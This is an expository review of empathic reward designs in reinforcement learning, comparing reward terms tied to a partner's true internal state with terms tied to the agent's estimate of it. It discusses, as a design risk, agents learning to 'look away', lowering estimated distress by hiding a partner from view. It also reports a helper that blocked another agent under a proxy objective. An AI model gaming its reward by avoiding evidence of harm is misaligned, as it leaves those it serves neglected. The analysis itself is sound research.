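# True and Perceived Partner States in Empathic Reward, and the Incentive to Look Away

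## What does it mean to tie one agent's reward to another's internal state?

Empathic reward is a design in which an artificial agent gets more reward when another agent, its partner, is well. The designer adds a term for the partner's distress to the reward from which the first agent learns. Researchers have tried the design mostly in small simulated worlds where one agent can reach food and its partner cannot. It is inspired by people and other social animals, who often feel bad when they see others suffer and feel relief when they help. An important and easily overlooked detail is whether the added term depends on the partner's actual state or on the state the agent perceives. The two differ whenever the agent is mistaken.

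### Reward as the relief of a need

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes all or part of the world's state and takes an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

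This scheme leaves the source of the reward open, and usually the designer just writes the reward down. Homeostatic reinforcement learning instead derives it from the needs of a body. Later studies build on the version in Keramati and Gutkin (2014), *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. It starts from an idea of the psychologist Clark Hull, influential in the 1940s and 1950s, that things reward an animal by reducing its needs. The agent has internal variables such as energy or temperature, and each has a set point, the value the agent is designed to maintain. The drive, D, is zero when every variable is at its set point and grows as any variable moves away from it. High drive stands for distress. The general formula raises each deviation to a power n, adds up the results and takes the m-th root. When m and n are both 2, drive is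 the ordinary straight-line distance from the set point.

The reward for a time step is the fall in drive. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, write it as

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1}),

where β is a positive constant that sets the scale. In one of their simulated worlds the set point for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, and β is 100. A meal adds 0.1 to the energy level and every time step uses up 0.003. Take an agent at −0.3, somewhat hungry, with a drive of 0.09. If it eats, its energy rises to −0.203, its drive falls to about 0.041, and it earns about 4.9. If it does nothing, its energy slips to −0.303 and it loses about 0.2. The same meal earns about 8.8 for an agent at −0.5. An agent already at the set point loses about 0.9 by eating, since overeating is a deviation too. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis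 to Reinforcement Learning*, count this dependence of value on need among the theory's matches with animal behaviour.

Because the formula pays for falls in drive, one might expect an agent to starve itself on purpose and then collect the reward for eating. Keramati and Gutkin proved that this gains it nothing so long as γ is below 1. Write out the discounted sum of rewards, collect the terms, and what remains is

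total reward = D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …).

The agent cannot change its starting drive D_0, so it collects the most reward by keeping the discounted sum of later drives as low as possible. If it starves itself, the loss comes first and the later gain counts for less. This argument fails when γ is exactly 1, because every rise in drive then cancels against a later fall, and only the first and last states affect the total reward.

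### Counting the partner's drive

Keramati and Gutkin left social rewards as an open problem, since no regulated bodily variable obviously stands behind them. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, offered an answer that borrows the partner's body. The agent's drive becomes

D = D_self + w·D_partner,

and the reward is still the fall in D. The coupling weight w says how strongly the partner's drive counts in the agent's own. Yoshida and Man set it to 0.5, so that a unit of the partner's drive weighs half as much as a unit of the agent's.

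The numbers from the eating example show what the extra term does. Suppose the agent holds one piece of food and stands next to its partner; the agent is at −0.1 and the partner at −0.5. Eating earns the agent 1.0 through its own relief and costs it 0.15 through the partner's slightly deeper hunger, 0.85 in all. Passing the food costs it 0.06 through its own hunger and earns 4.38 through the partner's relief, 4.32 in all. With w at 0, eating would earn 1.0 and passing would lose 0.06, and the agent would have no reason to share. The coupling does not make it a saint, though. If both agents stood at −0.3, eating would pay 4.8 and passing 2.3. (These are rewards for a single step. A trained agent weighs the whole discounted sum.)

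### State, display and estimate

One possible source for the value of D_partner is the partner's actual state. In a simulator, the partner's energy level is a variable in the program, so the code that computes the reward can read it directly. Yoshida and Man's first experiments worked this way.

Outside a simulator, an observer usually gets only a partner's outward display, such as a face, a posture or a cry. Yoshida and Man built an artificial version using a small neural network with fixed random weights. It turned each agent's internal state into an "expression" of five numbers, which the other agent could see. Both agents had the same network, much as members of one species share ways of showing pain.

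The agent can estimate its partner's internal state from the partner's expression. Yoshida and Man's agent first learned to infer internal states from expressions by training on itself, because it had access to both its own expression and the state that produced it. It then applied the same decoder to its partner's expression and computed the partner's drive from the result.

An agent may not realize that its partner is starving because the partner doesn't show it, or because the agent misreads clear signs or is facing the other way. People and many animals can hide their distress, but Yoshida and Man's simulated partner cannot, because its expression follows from its state by a fixed rule.

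A true-state term is a coupled reward term that uses the partner's actual state, w·D(s_partner). An estimate-based term, w·D(ŝ_partner), uses what the agent or some part of it infers about that state. A reward for the display itself, such as one for every smile, is also estimate-based, since it amounts to a very crude inference that whoever smiles is well. If the partner is at −0.5 but its display leads the agent to infer −0.1, the true-state term adds 0.125 to the agent's drive. The estimate-based term adds only 0.005, so the partner's severe hunger barely affects the agent's drive.

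The formula for total reward also holds when part of D is an estimate, because its derivation assumes only that D is a series of numbers. An agent whose reward depends on this estimate therefore learns to keep the partner's *estimated* drive low. Feeding the partner is one way to do that. If the estimate were always accurate, the agent could lower it only by improving the partner's actual state.

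An agent's reward module, which computes its reward, can have different inputs from its policy, which chooses its actions. Yoshida and Man's four experimental conditions are the four combinations of whether the reward module receives the partner's internal state and whether the policy does.

| Condition | Policy observes the partner's state | Partner's drive counts in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
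| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

Cognitive and affective empathy have narrower senses here than in psychology. Cognitive empathy is observing the partner's state without any reward for improving it, and affective empathy is having the partner's drive added to one's own. Yoshida and Man compared how much the agents helped under each arrangement, with true and with inferred states. In their affective condition, the agent's reward changes with the partner's hunger, but its policy doesn't observe that hunger. The reverse is also possible, with a planner that knows much more than the reward module does. "Looking away" therefore has to be defined broadly, as any act that keeps information about the partner's distress from reaching the reward module, including turning a camera aside or not asking.

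### The same gap inside a single body

A reward that follows an estimate is not peculiar to social agents. An animal that eats something has to wait for digestion before its body gains anything, yet the food rewards it at once. Keramati and Gutkin's explanation is that taste and smell supply an estimate of what the food will do. Call the animal's internal state H, the food's real effect K, and the effect its taste suggests K_taste. The reward is then

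r = D(H) − D(H + K_taste),

while the body itself moves from H to H + K. Reward goes by the taste and the body by the nutrients.

Saccharin is sweet but has no calories, so its K_taste is large and its K is zero. Suppose a sip of it tastes like a meal worth 0.1, with the same numbers as in the eating example but without the small penalty for each time step. Three real meals of that size take an agent from −0.3 to its set point and earn it 5, then 3, then 1; a fourth would earn −1. Each sip of saccharin earns 5 for as long as the agent trusts the taste, because the agent stays just as hungry as before.

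*Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* recounts how Sheffield, Roby and Campbell showed that a reinforcer with virtually no food value could still reward an animal, which counted against Hull's theory. The theory can explain this result if the animal overestimates food value from taste, but sweetness may instead be pleasant whatever the body needs. Keramati and Gutkin allow for something similar when they model overeating of very palatable food by adding a bonus to the reward that does not depend on drive.

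Keramati and Gutkin's evidence on water is firmer. In a 1969 experiment that they re-analyse, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth. Animals that got the same amount through a tube into the stomach never learned to peck the key. Yet when the experimenter split the water between mouth and tube, the animals stopped responding after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. So the animals had to taste the water to learn, but their thirst depended on how much water entered the body by either route. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents reproduce both results.

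Maximizing reward therefore protects the body only if the taste-based estimate is unbiased, as Keramati and Gutkin state. Evolution can tune the estimate over generations, and experience can update it within one life. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, traced some of the machinery for learning from experience. They recorded from dopamine neurons, midbrain cells central to learning from reward, while thirsty mice drank. Many of the neurons fired as the mice licked, and a second wave of activity came about ten minutes after drinking began, roughly when water reaches the blood. A salty solution that mice will drink but that ultimately dehydrates them triggered only the first response. The mice also learned to prefer one fluid to another purely because it rehydrated them better, but they failed to learn this when the experimenters silenced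 the dopamine neurons after drinking.

The body has a similar check for sugar. In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) found that cells in the lining of the upper intestine distinguish sugar from sweetener and signal the difference to the brain through the vagus nerve. Mice's preference for sugar depended on this signal. Given sugar and a sweetener that taste equally sweet, mice come to prefer the sugar within 48 hours, according to the review *Sweet Taste Is Complex*. Blocking the pathway from the gut abolishes this learned preference but leaves the inborn liking for sweetness unchanged, so the gut signal seems to supplement taste without overriding it. The signal reaches the brain without the animal having to seek it out.

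### Why an error about a partner can last

If an agent wrongly believes that a hungry partner is well fed, nothing in its own body later corrects the mistake, and the structure of the reward makes this worse. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, only the effect of the food is estimated. The starting point H is the animal's actual state, read afresh each time, so an animal that has just drunk saccharin begins the next step as hungry as it really is. In an estimate-based reward term for a partner, however, D_t and D_{t+1} are both estimates, so a wrong belief at one step can be the starting point for the next.

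Learning does not necessarily correct the error either. Yoshida and Man's agent trains its decoder by comparing the state it decodes from its own expression with its own actual state. It never uses the partner's actual state in that comparison. If the partner's body worked differently, or its face showed hunger in another way, the decoder could become perfectly accurate about the agent and stay wrong about the partner indefinitely.

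The agent also has some control over the evidence it gets about its partner's state, because it can walk away from its partner. A hungry animal can't escape the signals from its own stomach this way.

The difference between sensing one's own state and sensing a partner's is one of degree. Errors about a partner do get corrected in practice, because the partner cries louder or collapses, or sometimes because a third party steps in. Agents can also misread their own bodies. Keramati and Gutkin assume for simplicity that the animal reads its internal state perfectly, and they suggest that dropping this assumption might help explain disorders such as anorexia nervosa. Still, an agent feels its own hunger whether or not it wants to, while it mostly learns of another's hunger through channels it can close.

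A designer therefore has to choose between two kinds of reward term, each with a drawback. A true-state term bases the reward on the partner's real condition, but it needs a reading of that condition, which is available in simulators but mostly not in the real world. An estimate-based term needs only a display from the partner and some way to interpret it, but some ways of computing the estimate reward the agent for not finding out that its partner is in distress.

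## Does coupling make artificial agents help, with true states and with inferred ones?

Coupling makes agents help in the small simulated worlds where researchers have tested it. Agents fed a hungry partner when the partner's drive counted in their own, but let it starve when they could see its hunger and its drive didn't count in theirs. Agents also helped when they had to infer the hunger from a display, though the evidence for this is more limited. Most of the evidence on coupling comes from Yoshida and Man, who presented their first experiments, all with true states, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and added inferred states in 2025.

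### The food-sharing world

The simplest of Yoshida and Man's worlds copies an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which two capuchin monkeys sat on either side of a mesh and the one with food shared it. In the simulation, the agent with the food chooses at every step between two actions, EAT and PASS. The partner can't act. Each agent has two energy levels, High and Low. An agent at High drops to Low with probability 0.1 per step and stays there until it gets food. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and a new one starts.

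Drive in this world is the negative logarithm of a desirability score, which is 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, so drive is about 0.05 at High and 3.0 at Low. Moving from Low to High is therefore worth 2.94 to the agent, and with the coupling weight w at 0.5, moving its partner from Low to High is worth 1.47.

An agent that counts only its own drive should always eat. If its energy is Low, only eating helps. If its energy is High, eating keeps it High, while passing carries a 10% risk of dropping. Yoshida and Man map all the transitions between states and find none in which passing is better for the agent's own energy, whatever the probability of getting hungry.

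They then trained agents in each of the four conditions, with 20 runs per condition, and measured how long both agents stayed alive, up to a limit of 2,000 steps. Agents with no empathy rarely passed food, and their episodes never got longer. Agents with cognitive empathy, which could see the partner's energy level but got no reward for raising it, did no better. In the affective and full conditions, where the partner's drive affected each agent's reward, both agents survived for long stretches.

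### Feeding a partner it cannot see

With affective coupling, the agent's reward depends on its partner's energy. But the only input to its policy in this world is its own energy level, so it cannot tell whether its partner is hungry.

The agent can still learn to help. During training, the learning algorithm makes an action more likely when the reward that follows tends to be higher than expected. Over thousands of steps, the agent often passes food when its partner is Low, and then receives a large reward. So it learns that passing food raises its reward on average, but it doesn't learn when the partner needs food.

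A short calculation shows why the agent should pass so often. Suppose the agent is High. Eating removes a 10% risk of losing 2.94, so it is worth about 0.29. Passing is worth 1.47 if the partner is Low, and about 0.15 if the partner is High, because it removes the same 10% risk at half the weight. Looking one step ahead, passing is better whenever the chance that the partner is Low exceeds one in nine. A partner that was High two steps ago and hasn't eaten since has a 19% chance of being Low. Surplus food does no harm here, since an agent at High cannot overeat.

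That matches what Yoshida and Man saw. Their affective agents passed food very often and the partner was seldom Low, which Yoshida and Man interpret as a strategy of oversupply.

In the full condition, the agent sees its partner's level directly. By the same calculation, it should eat when it is Low itself, pass when it is High and its partner is Low, and eat when both are High. In test runs of 1,000 steps, full agents did pass to a Low partner more often than affective ones. The affective agents scored about the same on this measure as agents with no coupling, but their partners were rarely Low, so there were few occasions to count.

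### Carrying food, overeating and accidents

Yoshida and Man's second world is a row of five positions, with the partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right. The agent has to fetch food with a GET action, and can then eat it on the spot or carry it to the partner. Energy is now continuous and follows the rules of the earlier eating example, so an overfed partner is in distress too. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

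An agent has plenty of time to feed both itself and its partner. A delivery takes about ten steps, counting the pick-up, four moves, the handover and four moves back. In ten steps each agent uses 0.03 of energy, and the delivered meal adds 0.1. An agent that brought its partner one meal about every 33 steps would keep the partner's energy level steady without ever observing it.

The results matched those of the food-sharing world. Agents in the none and cognitive conditions didn't learn to help and their episodes stayed short, while coupled agents kept themselves and their partners alive. But under affective empathy the partner's drive varied a lot. Yoshida and Man recorded the partner's energy each time it ate and suggest that the affective agent fed it regardless of its energy level because the agent could not see that level. The reward module used the partner's exact state, but the policy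 didn't have that information, so the care was still clumsy.

The third world is a two-dimensional field where both agents move freely and gather food, which they can eat or, when they are close enough, hand to each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and from then on only its partner can save it. At each step, each agent also has a 0.0005 probability of an accident that drops its energy straight to −0.7. Energy drains by 0.001 per step, so a stranded agent has about 300 steps before it reaches −1 and the episode ends.

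Training took 20 million steps, compared with 25,000 in the food-sharing world. The two agents shared one network and learned from their pooled experience. Again, only coupled agents learned to help. In one sequence from the affective condition, an agent collects a food pellet, returns to its immobilised partner and feeds it until it can move again. The two papers give different values for a meal in this world (0.3 in 2024 and 0.1 in 2025), but the pattern is the same in both.

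### Learning to read the partner

In all of these runs, the simulator gave the agent its partner's true energy. An agent could instead infer what another feels from its own experience, and robotics researchers had already tried versions of this. Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, put an agent in a grid world with a dangerous object. Colliding with the object scrambled the agent's steering, so a command to go right moved it left. The agent constantly predicted its next position, and Feng and colleagues defined its pain as a failure of that prediction. An agent in pain turned red, and it could see its own colour. After 100 rounds of training, its network had linked the colour red to pain.

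Feng and colleagues then placed the trained agent in a safe zone and a second agent in the danger zone. A switch in the safe zone opened a passage between the two. When the second agent got hurt and turned red, seeing it activated the first agent's pain neurons. The first agent learned by trial and error to go to the switch as fast as possible. This let the second agent escape and turn green again, which ended the shared pain. The researchers modelled the task on an experiment in which rats learned to open a container and free a trapped companion.

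In Yoshida and Man's version, the internal state is continuous. A fixed encoder network turns an agent's energy level into a display, and a self-decoder maps the display back to an energy level. Each network has 20 hidden units. The agent trains the decoder on its own energy levels, minimizing mean squared error, while it is still learning how to act, so the reward is unreliable at first and improves as the decoder does. At every step, the agent decodes its partner's display into an inferred energy level, squares that level to estimate the partner's drive, and adds half of the result to its own drive.

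The agent can also use the partner's display as an input to its policy. The policy receives the five raw numbers in what Yoshida and Man call type A, and the inferred energy level in type B. They tested inferred states in the food-sharing world and in the row of five positions, but not in the open field. In both environments, affective and full agents learned to feed their partner, and cognitive agents did not.

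To check whether the decoder was responsible, they repeated the runs with a decoder that kept its random starting weights. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the five-position world, over 20 runs each. The ± figures appear to be 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | What the policy receives about the partner | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
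| Cognitive, type A | Display | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, type B | Inferred state | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | Nothing | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Full, type A | Display | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Full, type B | Inferred state | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

The cognitive figures are about what one would expect if the partner never got a meal, since a partner that starts at its set point and uses 0.003 per step reaches −1 after 334 steps.

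The type A row of the full condition is the most informative about the gap between true and perceived states. The policy received the same raw display, and so the same evidence about the partner's hunger, whether or not the decoder had been trained. Only the reward module's reading differed. With the untrained decoder's poor reading, average survival fell from 2625 steps to 1125, so the policy's access to the evidence did not make up for a reward based on an inaccurate reading.

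The effect of training the decoder is much less certain in the affective condition, because the two intervals mostly overlap. The difference between type A and type B was not significant either.

Nobody has explained why agents with an untrained decoder helped. Their partners lived three to five times as long as those of cognitive agents, although the reward depended on the output of a random network. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result, and it did not occur in the food-sharing world. They suspect it has to do with energy being a continuous variable, and call for more experiments.

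With 20 runs, an interval of ± 791 implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 1,700 steps, which is more than the average itself. So some random decoders probably worked well and many hardly at all. A random network's output still varies with the partner's energy, and by luck it may rise as the partner gets hungrier. In the five-position world, a well-fed agent has time to spare and loses almost nothing by making a delivery, so even a weak accidental link could be enough to make it feed the partner. In the food-sharing world, every pass uses up a chance for the agent to protect its own energy, and a weak link would not outweigh that loss. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by plotting each random decoder's output against the partner's true energy and checking whether the decoders whose output rises with hunger are the ones from the long runs.

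A trained decoder may be least accurate when the partner is severely hungry. It learns only from energy levels that the agent itself has experienced. An agent that has become good at feeding itself is seldom severely hungry, so the decoder may have few recent examples of the displays that matter most in a partner. Yoshida and Man judged the decoder by how long the agents survived and did not separately report its error on the partner's states.

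### A controller that can be taken apart

A trained network is hard to inspect, and one can't easily say which of its parts produces the helping. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the contrast in a hand-written controller that does no learning and whose every update is open to view. The core of it is

d = max(0, s − E_model) + λ·max(0, s − Ê_partner)

E_pred = E_model − k_h·d

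error = E_true − E_pred

new E_model = E_model + k_pe·error,

with the energies kept between 0 and 1. Here s is the set point, E_model is the agent's running estimate of its own energy, Ê_partner is its figure for the partner's energy, and λ is the coupling weight. Distress d is the agent's own shortfall plus the weighted shortfall of its partner. The agent predicts that its energy will sink in proportion to d, compares the prediction with its actual energy at the next step, and corrects its estimate by a fraction k_pe of the error.

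The controller computes valence (how good or bad its condition is) and arousal from the distress and the error. It chooses an action by simulating possible sequences and scoring each by its own predicted condition. The score weights valence at 2.0, arousal at −1.2, activity in its recurrent loop at −0.8 and error in its energy budget at −0.4. It has no separate term for the partner's welfare, so the partner's need can influence a choice only by raising the agent's own distress.

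Sanyal argues that this coupling is more than a relabeled reward for helping, because the partner's need disturbs the agent's self-regulation before any scoring, and cutting that one connection ends the helping but leaves the planner intact. But deleting a partner term from an ordinary reward function would do the same. In both designs, the agent tries to improve a quantity that depends on a figure for the partner's energy, and the accuracy of that figure matters equally.

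In the one-step task, the agent has an energy of 0.55 and its partner has 0.20. The agent also has a piece of food, which adds 0.25 to the energy of whoever eats it. If the agent eats the food, it ends at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19; if it passes the food, they end at 0.54 and 0.44. Sanyal solved this case exactly and found that the agent eats when λ is below about 0.91 and passes the food when λ is above that.

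Sanyal's threshold of 0.91 is high compared with Yoshida and Man's w of 0.5, probably mainly because the two drives have different shapes. Yoshida and Man square the shortage, which makes a severe one count far more than a mild one, so a starving partner outweighs a slightly hungry agent even at a low weight. Sanyal's drive is linear, so a unit of energy relieves as much distress in a mildly hungry agent as in a starving one, and the partner's need has to count nearly as much as the agent's own before passing gives the higher reward.

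The longer task takes place in a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in the middle. The agent starts in the middle, plans ten steps ahead and has 18 steps in total. Without coupling, it fetched the food and ate it. With coupling, it carried the food to the partner and handed it over at step 9.

| Corridor task | Without coupling | With coupling |
|---|---|---|
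| Partner recovers | Never | Always |
| Agent's final energy | 0.745 | 0.605 |
| Partner's final energy | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Mutual viability | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Sanyal repeated every condition with 64 random seeds, but both tasks are deterministic, so the repeats of each condition were identical. They confirm that the program is stable but add no statistical evidence.

The lesion experiments come closest to separating the partner's true state from its perceived one. In one set of runs, Sanyal switched off the coupling. In another, he left it on but fed it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. A sham lesion, which changed nothing, served as the control. In both tasks, the agent kept helping under the sham lesion but stopped under both real ones. The incorrect value changed neither the partner's hunger nor the strength of the coupling, but the partner still ended the corridor task with an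 energy of 0.02 because the agent acted on the value it received. Sanyal corrupted this value himself, and the agent had no means of doing so.

Even an accurate signal did not always produce help. Sanyal varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 under three levels of metabolic load, which changed how much energy living and moving used and how much food restored. Under low load, helping appeared at 0.25 and persisted up to 1, though the agent sacrificed much more at 1. Under medium and high load, the agent never helped at any value of λ, and mutual viability fell to 0.038 and 0.024. Sanyal calls this a boundary of feasibility. The planner's short horizon may contribute, because the successful rescue delivers the food at step 9 of a ten-step plan, leaving almost no time for the benefit to affect the score.

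### Why observing alone did nothing

Agents that observed the partner's state without coupling never helped in any of these experiments. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) cites Yoshida and Man's result to support the broad claim that care arises when an agent's self-maintenance extends to include others. The result is solid in the environments tested, but it supports that claim less strongly than it seems to, because observation alone had almost no chance to change the agents' behavior.

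In Sanyal's controller, this result follows from the equations. When λ is 0, the partner's energy drops out of d and has no other way to affect the score. Sanyal acknowledges this, and says that the result concerns this architecture and does not rule out that observation could support helping in richer systems.

Yoshida and Man's worlds leave one other route open. An episode ends when the partner fails, so a self-interested agent that could see the failure coming might feed the partner just to keep the episode going. Whether that pays depends on what the end of an episode costs the agent. For an episode that stops after T steps, with no reward afterwards and the scale β left out, the discounted sum comes to

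total reward = D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + … + γ^(T−2)·D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)·D_T.

The last term equals what the agent would lose if its drive stayed at D_T forever, so ending the episode is equivalent to keeping the agent in its final condition. A self-interested agent that is well fed when its partner starves therefore loses nothing, and may even gain by avoiding the hunger and accidents of later steps. The cognitive agents could see their partner's hunger but had no reason to act on it, even though the episode would end if the partner starved.

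*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different framework. Its agents play simultaneous-move games and choose actions by expected free energy, which scores how well the likely outcomes match the agent's preferences and how much the agent would learn. Each agent learns a model of its opponent, and a separate parameter sets how much the opponent's welfare counts. Cooperation came mainly from that parameter, and learning about the opponent didn't produce it on its own. According to the paper, any architecture that keeps the model of the partner separate from the weight on the partner's outcomes should give the same result.

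That seems right, and it makes the negative finding close to a consequence of the design. If helping leaves the agent worse off, brings no later benefit and isn't part of its objective, a good optimiser won't help, however much it knows. The positive finding is more informative. With only a modest weight on the partner's drive, agents learned the whole sequence of fetching, carrying and handing over by ordinary trial and error, even when the weight applied to an inferred state instead of the true one.

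### A display that was always in view

None of the agents could control what it learned about its partner. In Yoshida and Man's decoder runs, the agent saw its partner's five-number display at every step, as clearly from the far end of the row as from the next position. The agent could not turn away from the display, and the partner could not mask its hunger. Feng and colleagues' agent also saw its companion's colour from the safe zone.

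Under those conditions, an estimate-based term behaves much like a true-state term with some noise added. A trained decoder infers hunger from a hungry partner's display at every step, so the agent has to feed the partner to lower the estimated drive. The success of the decoder runs is therefore little evidence of what an agent would do if it could lower the estimate by blocking its view of the partner. Testing this requires an environment with an action that hides the partner.

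The rule for ending episodes also worked in the partner's favour. When a partner starved to death, an accurately decoded display showed extreme hunger, and because the episode ended there, the penalty for that hunger stayed in the agent's total reward. A partner at −1 has a drive of 1, which at w = 0.5 adds 0.5 to the agent's drive. If the agent had last estimated that its partner was comfortable, the same death would have left a penalty near zero. The partner's true state therefore affected the agent's return by determining when the episode ended, but the size of the penalty still depended on the agent's estimate.

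Sanyal removed this link by letting the agent's episode continue after the partner's death, so that the ending could not create a hidden incentive. His controller has a different limitation, which is that it corrects its estimate of its own energy against the true value at every step but does not correct Ê_partner. The ordinary runs don't require that correction because the simulation supplies the partner's actual energy. When Sanyal substituted a wrong value, the controller could not detect the error.

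## How much is lost when other agents' true rewards are replaced by estimates?

The loss ranges from almost nothing to a complete breakdown of cooperation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) compared groups of agents that received each other's true rewards with groups that had to estimate them. These agents have no energy level or set point. Other agents' rewards play the role that the partner's drive plays in Yoshida and Man's design, so the results bear on true-state and estimate-based terms by analogy.

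### Judging others by one's own reward

Each agent learns a model of its own reward. The model takes a transition (what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed next) and predicts the reward that came with it. The agent then applies the model to the other agents' transitions:

r̂_ij = f_i(o_j, a_j, o′_j).

Here f_i is agent i's reward model, and r̂_ij is what agent i would have earned in agent j's place. Yoshida and Man's self-decoder also learned from the agent's own case, but inferred an internal state instead of a reward. In the main experiments, every agent earns the same reward for the same event, so an agent that can predict its own reward well can also predict the other agents' rewards well.

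A single reward says little about who is doing well, so each agent keeps a fading sum of every agent's rewards, x_j. These sums feed a social preference, a term that makes an agent's objective depend on how the others are doing. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average sum rises. An agent with a "social value orientation" weighs its own sum against the others' average in a fixed ratio. An inequity-averse agent dislikes gaps in either direction:

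F_i = −α·mean_j max(0, x_j − x_i) − β·mean_j max(0, x_i − x_j),

where α is the penalty for being behind and β the penalty for being ahead. (If a transition leaves the reward uncertain, the model predicts its mean, which can bias a nonlinear term like this one.)

Mohamed and colleagues use the estimates in two ways. The simpler one adds F_i to the agent's reward. The other leaves the reward unchanged and alters the weight of the policy update. This weight normally depends on how an outcome compares with the prediction of the agent's critic, a network that predicts future reward. Mohamed and colleagues add a score for how far others' outcomes exceed what the agent's own critic would have predicted in their position. Actions that help others then become more likely, even though the agent's reward is still purely its own.

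When the estimates go into the reward, an optional look-ahead adds the future reward the critic expects from the other agent's position. For example, an agent that has just cleaned a polluted river has earned nothing yet, but apples will soon grow for it to eat.

### Three games in which selfish agents do badly

In Escape Room, each agent can stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. An agent that pulls the lever receives a reward of −1. With five agents, at least three have to pull in the same step to open the door, and every agent at the door then receives a reward of 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door. Selfish agents never learn to pull, because pulling only benefits other agents.

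Clean Up is a grid world with a river and apples that each give a reward of 1. The apples stop growing when waste fills the river, and cleaning the river earns no reward. Five agents play for 1,000 steps.

Commons Harvest has seven agents, who need to harvest with restraint because apples grow back faster near other apples and never grow back once a patch is bare. Agents can also fire a beam that reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

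Mohamed and colleagues tuned each type of learner on three random seeds and then trained it from scratch on eight new ones. The figures below are averages over those eight runs.

### The cost in total reward

The table gives the group's total return for the two preferences that add up outcomes. The learners under "True rewards" and "Estimates in the reward" are the most closely matched. Apart from their tuned settings and a short warm-up for the reward model, they differ only in where the other agents' rewards come from.

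| Game and preference | Selfish | True rewards | Estimates in the reward | Estimates in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, benevolent | −0.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| Escape Room, value orientation | −0.3 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Clean Up, benevolent | 248 | 1,530 | 1,512 | 1,286 |
| Clean Up, value orientation | 248 | 1,405 | 1,357 | 1,205 |
| Commons Harvest, benevolent | 211 | 657 | −1,604 | 416 |
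| Commons Harvest, value orientation | 211 | 744 | 280 | 213 |

In Clean Up, agents did 1% to 3% worse when their reward used estimates of other agents' rewards instead of the true values, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Every agent there can eat an apple and learn what it is worth. Mohamed and colleagues still had to guard against forgetting, because an agent that only cleans stops getting rewards from apples. They had each agent store its own rewarded transitions and keep training the model that estimates rewards on them.

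In Escape Room, everything was lost when estimates replaced true rewards. An agent that has never stood at an open door has never earned the 10 points, so its model predicts no reward when another agent earns them, and the social term stays at zero. An agent that receives true rewards learns about the 10 points as soon as anyone collects them. The look-ahead got learning started here because the critic's values differed between positions before the model had learned to predict any reward. Inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead reached the full 17.

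Agents can solve the game using estimates of each other's rewards, but few designs succeed. Mohamed and colleagues tried 16 estimate-based variants with groups of two to twelve agents. At every group size, at least one variant reached the optimum. Seven came within 10% of it with two agents, but only two or three did with larger groups.

The largest loss that the look-ahead did not repair was in Commons Harvest, where the average was −1,604 (95% interval ±4,721). Only the beam can push the total that low, so the agents must have been shooting at each other in some runs. A more cautious setting of the same learner scored 214, about the same as selfish agents. The reward model was weakest in this game. It used image features the agent had learned for choosing actions, and the beam's penalty of 50 far outweighed the 1 point for an apple. Some of the loss may therefore come from a poor estimator,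 and Mohamed and colleagues think a better one might narrow the gap.

A substitute for the true reward can also train an agent better than the true reward does. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to maximise another agent's choice, roughly the variety of states it could reach next, without telling them its goal. In a game of tag, these helpers protected the other agent better than helpers that shared its true reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the true reward changed only when the agent was caught, while the choice measure gave feedback at every step. The same measure failed when the other agent's goal, an apple, lay in a dead end. Dead ends offer little choice, so a short-sighted helper blocked the entrance and kept the other agent out.

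### Who gets the apples

A group can have a high total while one member has nothing. To detect this, Mohamed and colleagues use Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns. With R_i for agent i's average return and N agents,

Nash welfare = exp[(1/N)·Σ log(1 + max(0, R_i + c))] − 1,

where c is 5 in Escape Room, which has negative returns, and 0 in the other games. If five agents share 1,530 apples equally, each gets 306 and the Nash welfare is 306. If four agents share them and the fifth gets none, it falls to about 116.

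| Learner in Clean Up | Total | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the reward | 1,512 | 84 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
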